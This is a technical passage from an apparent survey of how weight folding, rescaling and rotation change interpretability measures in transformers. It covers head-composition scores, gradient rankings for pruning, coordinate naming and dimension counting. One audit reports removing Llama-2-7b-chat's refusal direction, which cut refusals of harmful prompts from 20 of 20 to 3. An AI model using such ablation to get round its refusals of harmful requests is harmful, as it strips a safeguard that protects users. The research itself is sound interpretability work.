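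Mismatched signs also cause errors. Sweeney applied a known signed permutation to Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small RMSNorm language model, and then moved a LoRA adapter, a compact trained update to the weights, onto the rewritten model. The adapter had raised accuracy at judging whether film reviews were positive to 0.945. After the move, it scored 0.944 with the correct reordering and signs, but with the reordering alone it scored 0.523, no better than the model with no adapter. The loss is so complete because a column with the wrong sign is off by twice its own length. If half the signs are negative, the expected squared error is twice the squared size of the entire update.

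A similar mismatch arises when someone uses a token's unembedding vector as a direction in the residual stream. According to TransformerLens, this is misleading without folding, because the final gain is applied between the residual stream and the unembedding. After folding, the unembedding vector includes the gain.

### How processing changes comparisons between heads

Researchers compare attention heads by their weights to guess which heads pass information to one another without running the model on any text. The Composition Score, which Elhage and colleagues introduced in 2021, does this for a head $h$ and a later head $h'$. To ask how far $h$ feeds the queries of $h'$, it combines the value-output product of the first with the query-key product of the second:

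$$\frac{\|W_{QK}^{h'}\,W_{OV}^{h}\|_F}{\|W_{QK}^{h'}\|_F\,\|W_{OV}^{h}\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score uses only products, so changing basis inside either head leaves it alone. Yamagiwa and colleagues propose the Projection Kernel instead. It takes the set of directions to which head $h$ can write and the set that the queries of $h'$ can read, and sums $\cos^2\theta_i$ over the principal angles between them, which are the successive smallest angles between directions in the two sets. If the two sets share five perpendicular directions and are otherwise at right angles, the result is 5. A change of basis inside a head does not alter the directions it can reach, so the Projection Kernel is invariant to it too.

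Both measures can nevertheless change when software folds the gains, because folding rescales the coordinates in which heads read. Yamagiwa and colleagues computed both for GPT-2 small with published and with processed weights. For each measure, they listed the 20 strongest connections from earlier heads to the queries, to the keys and to the values of later heads, 60 in all. Of these, 57 stayed on the list with the Projection Kernel, but only 16 did with the Composition Score: one of the 20 connections to queries, four of those to keys and 11 of those to values. A diagram of the model's strongest query connections by Composition Score would therefore change almost entirely with a loading option.

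The two versions differ less across all 10,296 pairs of heads. For the Projection Kernel, the correlation between them averages 0.989 over the possible pairings of matrices. For the Composition Score, the lowest correlation is 0.546, for the pairing of key and output weights. Overall agreement can hide large changes among the top-ranked pairs, which are the ones researchers usually draw.

There is good reason to compute the Composition Score from processed weights. In the model, the output of head $h$ passes through the mean subtraction and the gains before head $h'$ reads it. The product of the processed matrices includes these two operations, while the product of the published matrices omits them. Both omit the division by the standard deviation, but that multiplies all coordinates by the same number. Rotating the residual stream of the processed model also leaves the score unchanged. Folded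 and centered weights therefore act as a canonical form for this comparison.

The Projection Kernel's stability is an empirical finding about GPT-2 small, not an invariance, as the three lost connections show. The measure is stable because it ignores strength, so a direction that a head barely reads counts as much as one that dominates the head's behaviour. Near-zero singular values in some GPT-2 heads indicate that such faint directions exist. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that query and key comparisons changed more than value comparisons, even though all three matrices undergo the same folding, but they did not determine why.

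## Ranking heads, neurons and weights by size or gradient

A transformer can have hundreds of attention heads and many thousands of neurons, so researchers often rank them before deciding which to study. They score each component by the size of its weights, its activations, or the gradient for its weights. Engineers use the same scores for pruning, or deleting components to make a model smaller. Several of these scores depend on how scale is split between two paired matrices, and the model's outputs do not determine that split.

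### One head with a scale of 10

For example, a model with no norm layer and a single residual stream coordinate might have a head of width 1 with a query weight of 3 and a key weight of 2. If the residual value is 1 at both positions, the query is 3, the key is 2 and the attention score is 6. If the loss rises by 0.2 for each unit of that score, the gradient is $0.2\times2=0.4$ for the query weight and $0.2\times3=0.6$ for the key weight. The head also has a value weight of 0.5 and an output weight of 4, so when it puts all its attention on one of these positions, it adds $1\times0.5\times4=2$ to the residual stream.

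Now multiply the query and value weights by 10, and divide the key and output weights by 10.

| | Original | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Query weight | 3 | 30 |
| Key weight | 2 | 0.2 |
| Attention score | 6 | 6 |
| Gradient for the query weight | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| Gradient for the key weight | 0.6 | 6 |
| Both gradients combined (root of the summed squares) | 0.72 | 6.00 |
| Value vector | 0.5 | 5 |
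| Output weight | 4 | 0.4 |
| Contribution to the residual stream | 2 | 2 |

A neighbouring head with a combined gradient of 2 would rank above this head in the original and below it in the rewritten version. For a general scale $c$ on the queries, with original gradient norms $g_Q$ and $g_K$, the combined gradient is

$$S(c)=\sqrt{\frac{g_Q^2}{c^2}+g_K^2\,c^2}.$$

Its minimum is $\sqrt{2g_Qg_K}$, which is 0.69 for this head. It has no maximum, because the key gradient grows without limit as $c$ increases.

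### The precedent: how sharp is a minimum?

Machine learning researchers had already met this problem in a debate about why trained networks do well on new data. One hypothesis is that they do well because training ends at a flat minimum, where the loss stays low if the weights move a little. At a sharp minimum, the loss rises quickly. Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that rescaling the layers of a ReLU network changes most measures of sharpness without changing the function the network computes.

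A single ReLU neuron is enough to see why. Give it incoming weight $w$ and outgoing weight $v$, and train it to output 6 for the input 1 with the loss $\tfrac12(vw-6)^2$. A standard measure of sharpness is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At any minimum of this loss the Hessian is

$$\begin{pmatrix}v^2&vw\\vw&w^2\end{pmatrix},$$

and its largest eigenvalue is $v^2+w^2$. Weights of 2 and 3 give a sharpness of 13, while 20 and 0.3 give about 400. Both versions compute the same function, so they do equally well on new data.

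Dinh and colleagues proved that any minimum with a nonzero Hessian can be rescaled into an equivalent one whose largest Hessian eigenvalue exceeds any chosen bound. Another definition measures flatness by the volume of the connected low-loss region around the minimum. For a network with one hidden layer, that volume is infinite at every minimum with nonzero weight matrices, because the weights can be rescaled indefinitely without leaving the region. They concluded that flatness provides little information about generalization until someone specifies the parametrization.

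Researchers responded with sharpness measures that do not change under rescaling, although *Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) warned that rescaling individual neurons could still change measures corrected for other kinds of rescaling. Invariant measures made the hypothesis testable, and the results have been mixed. *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima* (2025) reports that some of these measures again linked flatness to generalization, but its own experiments found sharper solutions in models that generalized better. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) found that even invariant sharpness is a poor indicator of generalization in modern settings. Transformer parameters can also change in ways other than rescaling without changing the model's function, and *A Link between Shock-wave Theory and Symmetry-reduced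 Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2026) cites work arguing that a meaningful measure of sharpness must account for these changes too.

### Any ranking is reachable

Gradient rankings of heads have the same problem. Kim proved that if a model's components can be rescaled independently and all their gradients are nonzero, then every ranking of them by combined gradient occurs in some equivalent form of the model.

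The proof uses the range of $S(c)$. Each head can reach any score above its own minimum. So pick a number larger than the minimum of every head, assign the heads scores above that number in whatever order you like, and solve for the scales. For a target score $t$, the equation is

$$g_K^2c^4-t^2c^2+g_Q^2=0,$$

which always has a positive solution for $c^2$ when $t$ is above the head's minimum. A head that ranked last can therefore come first, and any chosen set of three heads can become the top three.

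Kim applied this construction to one layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads using scales from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and no logit changed by more than 0.000008. The theorem also covers SwiGLU neurons, through their up and down weights. In grouped-query attention, it covers whole groups but not the query heads inside a group.

### What happened in trained models

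A theorem about possible scales doesn't establish how easily rankings change, so Kim tested trained models. The main set has 66 comparisons on four English classification tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), spotting paraphrases (MRPC), judging whether one text supports another (MNLI), and judging whether a text answers a question (QNLI). The models were DistilBERT, BERT, ELECTRA and RoBERTa, all with 12 heads per layer. For each comparison, Kim chose one layer and one pair of matrices, either query and key or value and output, and gave each head a different scale between 0.125 and 10. After checking that the predictions stayed the same, Kim used 128 examples to rank the heads by gradient before and after rescaling.

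The median overlap between the two lists of top three heads was one third, or one shared head. Choosing three heads out of 12 at random, twice, would give an average overlap of one quarter, so under these scales the gradient ranking was barely more repeatable than chance. Some privacy-preserving training methods shrink an example's gradient when its size exceeds a threshold, and the rewriting also moved a median of 20.8% of examples across that threshold.

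Deleting the selected heads shows whether the disagreement affects accuracy. When Kim removed the three top-ranked heads of a layer, the accuracy of the two resulting models differed by up to 10 percentage points. When Kim removed the three lowest-ranked heads instead, it differed by at most 1.5 points.

Among the text classifiers, the largest gap came from ranking all of a model's heads together and deleting the lowest 15%. In ELECTRA fine-tuned on SST-2, this removed 22 of 144 heads. The published weights and a form with rescaled queries and keys agreed on 18 of the 22. The unpruned model scores 95.18%. Pruning by the rescaled form lowered the score to 94.84%, while pruning by the published weights lowered it to 50.92%, which is close to guessing. Pruning by the published weights had removed every head in the final layer, whereas pruning by the rescaled form left two. Since the published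 weights did worse here, there is no reason to assume that the weights a developer releases give the more meaningful ranking.

The effect also appeared in an image classifier, in two sizes of GPT-2 and in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter language model with grouped-query attention. For the image classifier and both GPT-2 models, the median top-three overlap was again one third. The image classifier also had the largest accuracy gap. After Kim deleted the top-ranked 15% of its heads, its accuracy was 15.75% when the ranking used the published weights and 89.62% when it used a form with rescaled values and outputs. In one layer of GPT-2 medium, the rankings from the two forms had no heads in common in their top three. Deleting one set of three raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error on text, from 46.75 to 46.92, while deleting the other raised it to 50.09.

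### Scales in a stress test and in published models

A published model is unlikely to have scales that vary by a factor of 80 between heads, so Kim measured the imbalance in eight public checkpoints, seven text classifiers and one image classifier, by computing the scale that would make the norms of each pair of matrices equal. These scales all lay between 0.837 and 1.077. The query and key norms of a head never differed by more than a factor of 1.19, and the value and output norms never by more than 1.43. Fine-tuning a DistilBERT model for three epochs left the imbalance essentially unchanged. A known result helps explain this. In the limit of small steps, gradient descent conserves the difference between the squared norms of such paired matrices, so a pair that starts out small and balanced tends to stay balanced.

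Changing the scale of a head by $c$ multiplies its combined gradient by a factor between $c$ and $1/c$. For the scales in the eight checkpoints, this factor is between 0.84 and 1.19, so rebalancing can swap two heads only if the higher score is less than about 1.43 times the lower one. Rebalancing therefore can't reverse a large lead in a raw gradient ranking from one of these checkpoints, but it can reorder heads with close scores. In the stress test, heads could trade places even when their scores differed by a factor of almost 80.

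Kim also used a milder range of scales, from 0.5 to 2. In DistilBERT the mean top-three overlap was then 0.79, compared with 0.51 for scales between 0.125 and 10. In RoBERTa it was between 0.56 and 0.63, depending on the task. Deleting the lowest-ranked 15% of RoBERTa's heads produced an accuracy gap between the two forms of 17.9 percentage points on the paraphrase task, but less than half a point on SST-2 and QNLI.

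Kim goes a little too far in treating the mild results as evidence that the imbalance in ordinary checkpoints is enough to change a conclusion. Even the mild range spans a factor of 4, whereas the checkpoints span about 1.3. Kim tested ordinary imbalance more directly by pruning RoBERTa on the paraphrase task from both its published weights and their balanced form, removing 28 heads over four rounds. Deleting low-ranked heads left accuracy at 89.22% with the published weights and 88.24% with the balanced ones, and deleting high-ranked heads left it at 68.63% with both. In this model, ordinary imbalance made little difference to accuracy.

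Larger scales could still arise in practice, since compression software may deliberately move scale between matrices and none of the eight checkpoints was a generative language model. Even if they don't, the theorem matters for what a ranking means, because a claim that a head is important to the function should hold in every equivalent form, including unlikely ones. A claim about a particular published file doesn't need to meet that standard if it states the file's scales.

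### Attention weights and value vectors

Attention patterns pass this test because the changes inside a head don't affect its attention scores. But they don't fully show what a head does, since a token can receive a lot of attention and contribute almost nothing to the head's output.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the contribution itself. If a head gives token $j$ the attention weight $\alpha_j$, that token adds

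$$\alpha_j f(x_j),\qquad f(x)=W_O(W_Vx+b_V)$$

to the head's output, and the length of this vector is the token's score. In BERT, many heads attend heavily to the separator token that marks the end of a text segment. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the vectors these heads take from the separator are so short that its contribution is generally small. Across heads and texts, the separator's attention weight and the length of $f(x)$ had a rank correlation of −0.69. This supports the idea that a head attends to the separator when it has nothing useful to add.

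They also tested the measure on a German-to-English translation model, using attention to match source words to their translations. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8% with attention weights and 25.0% with the lengths of the contributions.

Taking the length after the output matrix matters because the value vector alone, $W_Vx+b_V$, can have any length, as the worked example showed. Comparing tokens within one head does not fix this. Suppose two tokens have the value vectors $(3,0)$ and $(0,2)$. Multiplying the second coordinate of the head's value vectors by 10 and dividing the second column of the output matrix by 10 leaves both tokens' contributions unchanged, but the second vector becomes $(0,20)$ and is now the longer one.

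The length of $f(x)$ does not change under any such rewriting inside the head or when the residual stream is rotated. However, it depends on whether the software has moved the value bias out of the head, as TransformerLens does by default. Take a head with output weights $(1,0,-1)$, a value bias of 2 and a token for which $W_Vx=-2$. With the published weights, the token's value is 0, so it contributes nothing. With the processed weights, its contribution is $(-2,0,2)$, which has length 2.83. Anyone who reports these lengths should therefore state whether they include the bias.

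### Sizes of weights and products

The simplest pruning rule, magnitude pruning, deletes the weights closest to zero. With a threshold of 1, it would keep both weights of a ReLU neuron whose incoming weight is 2 and outgoing weight is 3. Rescaling these weights to 20 and 0.3 doesn't change what the neuron computes overall, but the rule would then delete the outgoing weight, removing the neuron's effect on the output.

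Multiplying weights along a path through the network avoids the problem, because the scales cancel: $2\times3$ and $20\times0.3$ are both 6. Gonon, Brisebarre and colleagues (2024), in *A Rescaling-Invariant Lipschitz Bound Based on Path-Metrics for Modern ReLU Network Parameterizations*, collect these products for all paths from input to output into one long vector $\Phi(\theta)$. If two sets of weights $\theta$ and $\theta'$ have no opposite signs, then the outputs differ by at most

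$$\|f_\theta(x)-f_{\theta'}(x)\|_1\le\max(\|x\|_\infty,1)\,\|\Phi(\theta)-\Phi(\theta')\|_1.$$

Pruning satisfies the condition on signs because it only sets weights to zero. The distance on the right is then the drop in the sum of absolute path products. Computing this drop takes two forward passes and doesn't require listing the paths. The method applies to many image networks but not to attention.

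For attention heads, the corresponding quantities are the norms of the query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$ and the value-output product $W_OW_V$. Changes of basis inside the head leave both alone. One can also get the norms without building the large product matrices, for example from

$$\|W_OW_V\|_F^2=\mathrm{tr}\big((W_O^\top W_O)(W_VW_V^\top)\big),$$

which for GPT-2 small only needs matrices of size 64 by 64 instead of 768 by 768. Folding the gains of the norm layer changes both norms, and folded weights are the better choice here for the same reason as with the Composition Score.

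Activation statistics need the same care. One pruning method removes the neurons whose activations vary least and replaces each with its average. Asiaee (2026), in *Causal Mechanism Reduction*, applied random scales between 0.01 and 100 to the neurons of a ReLU network. The sets of neurons that the method kept in different forms of the network had a Jaccard overlap (the number in both sets divided by the number in either) of 0.35, about what random selection would give. Multiplying the variance by the squared norm of the outgoing weights gives

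$$\mathrm{Var}(a_j)\,\|w^{\text{out}}_j\|^2,$$

where a factor of $c^2$ in the variance cancels a factor of $1/c^2$ in the weights. With this score, every form of the network kept the same neurons.

### Gradients that survive

Multiplying an activation by its gradient also cancels the scale, because scaling a neuron's activation by $c$ divides its gradient by $c$. For a vector of activations $a$ with gradients $g$, any invertible change of basis leaves the sum $\sum_i a_ig_i$ unchanged. Some methods add up absolute values instead. Rescaling individual neurons leaves $\sum_i|a_ig_i|$ unchanged, but mixing them can change it. For example, $a=(1,1)$ and $g=(1,-1)$ give an absolute sum of 2, but rotating both vectors by 45 degrees gives $(1.41,0)$ and $(0,-1.41)$, whose absolute sum is 0.

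Some pruning methods multiply each head's output by a factor of 1 and differentiate the loss with respect to that factor. The resulting score is the sum, over the components of the head's output vector, of each component times its gradient. Rescaling weights inside the head therefore cannot change the score if the output stays the same. The theorem about arbitrary rankings is about weight gradients and does not apply to this score.

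Gradients with respect to the model's input are the same in every form of the model because the input itself doesn't change. Kim confirmed this for the image classifier on 32 images, where the pixel gradients from the two forms had cosine similarities of at least 0.99998. For a language model, the nearest equivalent is the gradient with respect to a token's embedding, which rotates with the residual stream but keeps its length. However, Dinh and colleagues pointed out that input gradients depend on how the input is represented, so standardizing the pixels beforehand would change them.

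| Measure | Unchanged by rescaling paired weights | Unchanged by mixing a head's internal coordinates | What else can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention pattern | yes | yes | – |
| Size of a weight or weight matrix | no | no | folding, centering |
| Norm of a weight gradient | no | no | folding |
| Length of a value vector | no | no | moving the value bias |
| Length after the output matrix | yes | yes | moving the value bias, centering |
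| Norm of query-key or value-output product | yes | yes | folding, centering |
| Activation × gradient, summed | yes | yes | moving the value bias |
| Activation × gradient, absolute values summed | yes | no | moving the value bias |
| Input gradient | yes | yes | representation of the input |

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is ablation, which means removing a component and measuring what happens to the output. Kim scores component $j$ by

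$$I_j=\sqrt{\mathbb E_x\,\|z(x)-z_{\setminus j}(x)\|^2},$$

where $z(x)$ are the model's logits and $z_{\setminus j}(x)$ are the logits without the component. This takes an extra forward pass over the data for every component, so ranking the 720 heads of GPT-2 large takes 720 passes.

Ablation results can still depend on convention in two ways. Setting a head's output to zero also removes the constant $W_Ob_V$ if the value bias is stored in the head, but not if the software has moved it to the layer's bias. Replacing the output with its average over a dataset gives the same result in both cases, because the average includes the constant whenever the head does. Adding the same vector to every token's unembedding shifts all the logits equally, but removing a head can change the size of that shift, so the norm of $z-z_{\setminus j}$ can depend on the vector. Subtracting the mean from $z-z_{\setminus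 j}$ before taking the norm, or comparing log probabilities, removes this dependence.

Balancing costs much less. It rescales each pair of matrices to equal norms before anyone computes a gradient, just as Terin does for a ReLU neuron. For queries and keys, the scale on the queries is

$$c=\sqrt{\|W_K\|_F/\|W_Q\|_F},$$

and the keys get $1/c$. Biases change along with their matrices. In the worked example, both forms end up with query and key weights of 2.45 and a combined gradient of 0.69. Balancing requires no extra passes and works with an existing pruning script, but the resulting scores still belong to a chosen canonical form.

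One can also leave the weights alone and multiply the norm of each matrix by the norm of its gradient:

$$I_h=\sqrt{\sum_p\|\theta_p\|^2\,\|\nabla_{\theta_p}L\|^2},$$

where $p$ runs over the matrices of the head. In the example, both the query and the key give a product of 1.2, before and after the rewriting, so the score is 1.70 in both forms. It needs only the usual backward pass. In all 66 of Kim's comparisons, ablation, balancing and this score each selected the same top three heads in both forms.

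Balancing and the norm-times-gradient score handle rescaling only. If someone mixes the internal coordinates of a head, both can change. A score that survives mixing has to depend on the product of the two matrices. For a value-output pair with gradients $G_V$ and $G_O$, Kim defines

$$I^2=\mathrm{tr}(P^{-1}G_VG_V^\top)+\mathrm{tr}(R^{-1}G_O^\top G_O)-\mathrm{tr}(R^{-1}\Psi^\top P^{-1}\Psi),$$

with $P=W_O^\top W_O$, $R=W_VW_V^\top$ and $\Psi=G_VW_V^\top$. The result is the length of the gradient with respect to the product $W_OW_V$, counting only the directions in which small changes to the two matrices can move it. If the loss rises by 0.1 for each unit that the example head contributes, the score is 0.1 in both forms. Besides the backward pass, it requires solving two small systems of equations, of size 64 for a GPT-2 head.

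This score requires both matrices to have full rank and the loss to depend on them only through their product. Value biases need the extra constant input described earlier. Queries and keys in a model with RoPE don't meet the second condition, because position-dependent rotations sit between the two matrices.

The score also applies to a LoRA adapter, whose update is a product of two thin matrices, but it gives one number for the whole product and does not rank the adapter's internal coordinates. No score could rank them consistently across every way of factoring the same product. Kim proved that deleting the coordinate with a given label can change the product by any amount from the product's smallest nonzero singular value upward, depending on the basis. In six trained adapters, rescaling typically replaced more than half of the 12 top-ranked coordinates, although this usually had little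 effect on accuracy after pruning.

A score that agrees across equivalent forms of a model can still be a poor guide to pruning. Kim notes that balancing makes both versions of ELECTRA lose the same heads, but those may be the wrong heads to remove. Asiaee pruned the final MLP of a small image transformer with several methods, then fine-tuned each result. All of them, including random pruning, finished within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.62% accuracy, so the invariant score had no clear advantage in that experiment.

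## Naming residual-stream coordinates and counting dimensions

Scores based on the size of a weight depend on how a model splits scale between paired matrices. A statement such as "coordinate 17 of the residual stream responds to French text" depends instead on which axes the weight file uses for the residual vector. Some methods for counting the dimensions that a model's activations occupy also depend on these axes.

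### One feature on two sets of axes

Suppose a model has two residual coordinates. The first is large when the text is French, and the second is large when the text contains a date. A French text without a date gives the vector $(4,0)$, and an English text with a date gives $(0,4)$. If we rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees and adjust the weights to compensate, these vectors become $(2.83,2.83)$ and $(-2.83,2.83)$. The model's outputs are the same, but neither coordinate stands for French or for dates any more.

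The rotation also changes the effect of editing a single coordinate. In the original model, setting the first coordinate to zero removes the French signal. In the rotated model, the same edit turns $(2.83,2.83)$ into $(0,2.83)$, which is $(2,2)$ on the original axes. Half of the French signal remains, and later layers also receive a date signal of the same size. To reproduce the original edit, a researcher has to remove the component along $(0.71,0.71)$, the rotated French axis. The French direction is therefore covariant, and it matches the first coordinate only in the original model.

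A random rotation spreads a feature more thinly when there are more coordinates. In a residual stream of 4,096 coordinates, a feature that occupied a single coordinate before the rotation has about 1/64 of its original strength in a typical coordinate afterward.

RMSNorm models that keep their gains generally allow only signed permutations of the coordinates, so coordinate 17 can become minus coordinate 203 but not a mix of several coordinates. If a single coordinate carries a feature in one such model, a single coordinate also carries it in every equivalent form of the model, although the coordinate's number and sign are arbitrary. Sweeney proves that signed permutations are the only orthogonal maps that always turn an edit of selected coordinates into another edit of selected coordinates.

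Unlike residual-stream coordinates, MLP neurons have a nonlinear function that prevents rotations from mixing them. A claim that a single neuron does something therefore still holds after both folding and rotation of the residual stream, although the neuron's number is arbitrary.

### Audits of published coordinate names

Sweeney tested how much this matters for existing work by relabeling the coordinates of several models, checking that the models still behaved the same, and comparing the coordinates identified by four kinds of analysis before and after the relabeling.

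The first analysis was a search for "knowledge neurons", MLP neurons in BERT that seem to store facts. For example, Dai and colleagues had linked the association between Ireland and Dublin to neuron 2141 in layer 9 and neuron 1122 in layer 10. Sweeney audited this analysis by reordering the MLP neurons, and the other three by applying signed permutations to the residual stream.

Sweeney examined a direction associated with refusing harmful requests in Llama-2-7b-chat. Following a method by Arditi and colleagues, Sweeney averaged the activations for 128 harmful prompts and for 128 harmless prompts, then took the difference between the two averages. With the selected direction removed, the model refused 3 of 20 harmful prompts, down from all 20. Sweeney then compared the direction's ten largest coordinates.

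Another audit used a steering vector, which researchers add to a model's activations to change its behavior. The vector came from the difference between sycophantic and honest answers in TinyLlama. The last audit ranked residual coordinates in four language models by activation times gradient.

| Analysis | Largest or mean error after relabeling | Named coordinates shared before conversion | After conversion |
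|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge neurons in BERT | 0.00003 in the MLP output | 0 of 2 | names restored |
| Refusal direction in Llama-2-7b-chat | 0.00003 in the logits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Sycophancy vector in TinyLlama | 0.00003 in the steering effect | 0 of 10 on average | effect preserved |
| Activation × gradient in four models | 0.00002 in the logits | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

The near-zero overlaps follow from the design, because TinyLlama has 2,048 residual coordinates and two random sets of ten share $10\times10/2048\approx0.05$ coordinates on average. Sweeney measured 0.05 for a sentiment vector in that model and 0.00 for its sycophancy and refusal vectors. More usefully, conversion recovers the original findings, so the relabeling changed only the names. For activation times gradient, conversion requires only reordering the coordinates, because a sign flip affects both factors and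 cancels in the product.

These audits do not cover rotations. If the residual stream were rotated, the refusal direction would have the same effect on the model but would generally spread over all 4,096 coordinates, so a list of ten coordinates would have no counterpart.

Even though coordinates can be relabeled, their names can still be a practical reference within a family of models, as long as the researcher identifies the weight file and no software has rotated the weights. When Sweeney compared several base models with versions that were trained further, 96.2% to 100% of coordinates matched their original positions.

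Features in a sparse dictionary have their own arbitrary numbering. Reordering them doesn't change the residual coordinates, and rotating the residual stream doesn't change the feature numbers if the dictionary rotates with it.

### Counting components against shuffled data

Even when researchers do not name coordinates, their results can depend on the axes, as with one way of counting the dimensions a set of activation vectors occupies.

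If the rows of a matrix $X$ are the vectors for $n$ tokens, with the mean of each column subtracted, the covariance matrix is $S=X^\top X/n$. Its diagonal contains the variance of each coordinate. Its eigenvalues, together called the spectrum, are the variances along the principal components, which are perpendicular directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Some components reflect relations between coordinates and others may be noise, so counting dimensions requires a rule for where to stop.

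Parallel analysis uses shuffled data to decide how many components to count. It shuffles each column of $X$ separately, which keeps every coordinate's values but breaks the relations between coordinates, and recomputes the eigenvalues. After many shuffles, it compares the largest eigenvalue of the original data with, say, the 95th percentile of the largest eigenvalues from each shuffle. If the original eigenvalue is higher, the method counts that component and tests the second largest in the same way, continuing until a component fails.

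Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, showed that this count depends on the axes. Suppose two coordinates have the first covariance matrix below, and a 45-degree rotation turns it into the second:

$$S=\begin{pmatrix}8&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^\top SR=\begin{pmatrix}4&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}.$$

Both have eigenvalues 8 and 0. On the original axes, shuffling only reorders the values of the first coordinate, so the shuffled eigenvalues are also 8 and 0. The largest real eigenvalue does not exceed the largest shuffled one, so the count is zero. On the rotated axes, the two columns are identical, and shuffling them separately makes them almost uncorrelated. With 192 tokens, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalue is about 4.6. The real eigenvalue of 8 exceeds this, so the count is one.

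In general, independent shuffles remove the covariance between coordinates on average and leave each coordinate's variance alone:

$$\mathbb E[S_{\text{shuffled}}]=\mathrm{diag}(S)\quad\text{before rotation},\qquad \mathbb E[S_{\text{shuffled}}]=\mathrm{diag}(R^\top SR)\quad\text{after}.$$

A rotation changes how much variance each coordinate has but leaves the spectrum unchanged. The largest eigenvalue of the average shuffled covariance can therefore lie anywhere from the mean variance per coordinate (4 in the example) to the largest eigenvalue of the unshuffled covariance (8). More shuffles give a more accurate estimate of the reference for a given set of axes, but the reference still depends on which axes are used.

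LayerNorm models permit fewer rotations, so Karasan constructed a separate three-coordinate example that keeps the all-ones direction fixed. The count again goes from zero to one if the data contain at least 40 tokens and the cutoff is the 95th percentile.

A different way of shuffling cannot fix the problem. Karasan proved that no method using only $X$ can keep the exact values of every coordinate, rotate consistently with the data, and remove the covariance between coordinates. Any direction can become a coordinate axis after some rotation, so a method that meets the first two requirements must preserve the data's distribution along every direction. Those distributions determine the whole cloud of points, so the method can only reorder the tokens, which leaves the covariance unchanged. A reference made of normally distributed noise with the same total variance rotates consistently but does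 not keep the exact coordinate values. The proof requires all rotations to be available, so it applies to RMSNorm models after folding but not to LayerNorm models, which allow only a restricted set of rotations.

### How much the counts changed

Karasan tested the effect in a system that judges whether a passage contains the evidence for an answer. The system uses parallel analysis to select components of the passage's activations, then measures how much of the answer's activations lies within them. It accepts the passage if this score exceeds a threshold.

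Karasan tested five small open models: Pythia-1B, SmolLM2-1.7B, Qwen3-0.6B, Qwen2.5-0.5B and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The questions fell into three domains: company filings, scientific papers, and problems that require combining several documents. Each passage with the evidence had a counterpart without it. Karasan applied five function-preserving rotations to each model and reused them in every domain, which gave 75 comparisons with 100 passages each. No rotation changed the test outputs.

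In the median comparison, the component count changed for 79% of passages and the decision based on the score changed for 26%. The order of a passage and its counterpart reversed for 10% of questions. The changes in the counts were small, with a median of 2 and a maximum of 12, compared with a median original count of 39, so it would still be accurate after the rotations to say that these passages typically occupy "about 40 components".

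The full system also divides each coordinate by its standard deviation before the analysis. This step depends on the axes too, so rotation can change the real spectrum as well as the shuffled reference. To isolate the reference's effect, Karasan repeated the test on the four RMSNorm models with centering only. Rotation then left the real spectrum unchanged, apart from rounding, but 1,141 of 1,200 counts changed.

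Rerunning the test with the same axes and a new random seed changed 74 of 1,200 counts and no decisions, so random shuffling was not the explanation. This control was run only once, and the centering test used one rotation per model. Using more shuffles made little difference. In four representative combinations of model and domain, the median share of changed counts was 87% with 50 shuffles and 86.5% with 200.

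Of the 7,500 rotated measurements, 5,025 gave a lower count and 1,238 gave a higher one. Karasan suggests that the rotations spread variance more evenly over the coordinates. That can't fully explain why most counts fell, because dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation already makes the variances equal, whichever axes are used.

Karasan also derived a lower bound on how much the count can vary over all rotations. For $d$ coordinates, $n$ tokens and the 95th percentile ($\alpha=0.05$), the bound is the number of real eigenvalues above

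$$c=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(S)}{d}+\mathrm{tr}(S)\sqrt{\frac{1-1/d}{(n-1)\alpha}}.$$

The first term is the average variance per coordinate, and the second allows for random variation between shuffles. With 896 coordinates and 192 tokens, an eigenvalue must account for about 32% of the total variance to exceed $c$, so the bound guaranteed a change for only 182 of 1,200 passages (15.2%), and never a change of more than one component. The observed counts often changed in the other passages too. The second term uses a very cautious inequality, which makes the bound valid but weak. The bound also does not apply to Pythia, the one LayerNorm model in the study.

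### Counts that use only the spectrum

Some counts avoid the problem because they use nothing except the eigenvalues. One is the number of components needed to reach 90% of the variance. Another is the participation ratio,

$$\frac{\left(\sum_k\lambda_k\right)^2}{\sum_k\lambda_k^2},$$

which equals $m$ when the variance is spread equally over $m$ directions. In the two-coordinate example, both measures give 1 on either set of axes.

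Karasan built two alternative scores for the passages. One keeps enough components to reach 90% of the variance, and the other includes every component but gives less weight to those with small eigenvalues. No rotation changed either score by more than 0.0000001. Removing the dependence on axes had little effect on how well the scores recognized passages with evidence. Their median AUROC, the probability that a random passage with evidence scores higher than one without, was 0.697 and 0.712, compared with 0.703 for parallel analysis. The probability that the model assigned to the answer did almost as well, at 0.689, so none of these scores is especially useful for the task.

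A spectral count still depends on what researchers choose to measure. A 95% threshold usually gives a higher count than a 90% threshold. The participation ratio can be low even when there are many small directions alongside a large one. With one eigenvalue of 1,000 and a thousand eigenvalues of 1, it is only about 4. Folding and centering can also change the spectrum, so researchers need to state which activations they measured and how the software processed the weights.

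### Why trained models have preferred axes

Training does not set a model's axes at random, so researchers might learn something about the model from regularities in its published coordinates, although the discussion so far has treated every set of axes as equally good.

Tim Dettmers found residual coordinates in large transformers with values up to 20 times larger than in any other. Elhage and colleagues found similar outliers in a 200-million-parameter model. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 in absolute value at some point in a test set. If the axes were random, large features should have been spread over many coordinates.

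To measure this without a threshold, they used kurtosis, which indicates how strongly extreme values dominate. For a vector with $d$ coordinates $x_j$ and mean $\mu$, it is

$$\kappa=\frac{\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac1d\sum_j(x_j-\mu)^2\right)^2}.$$
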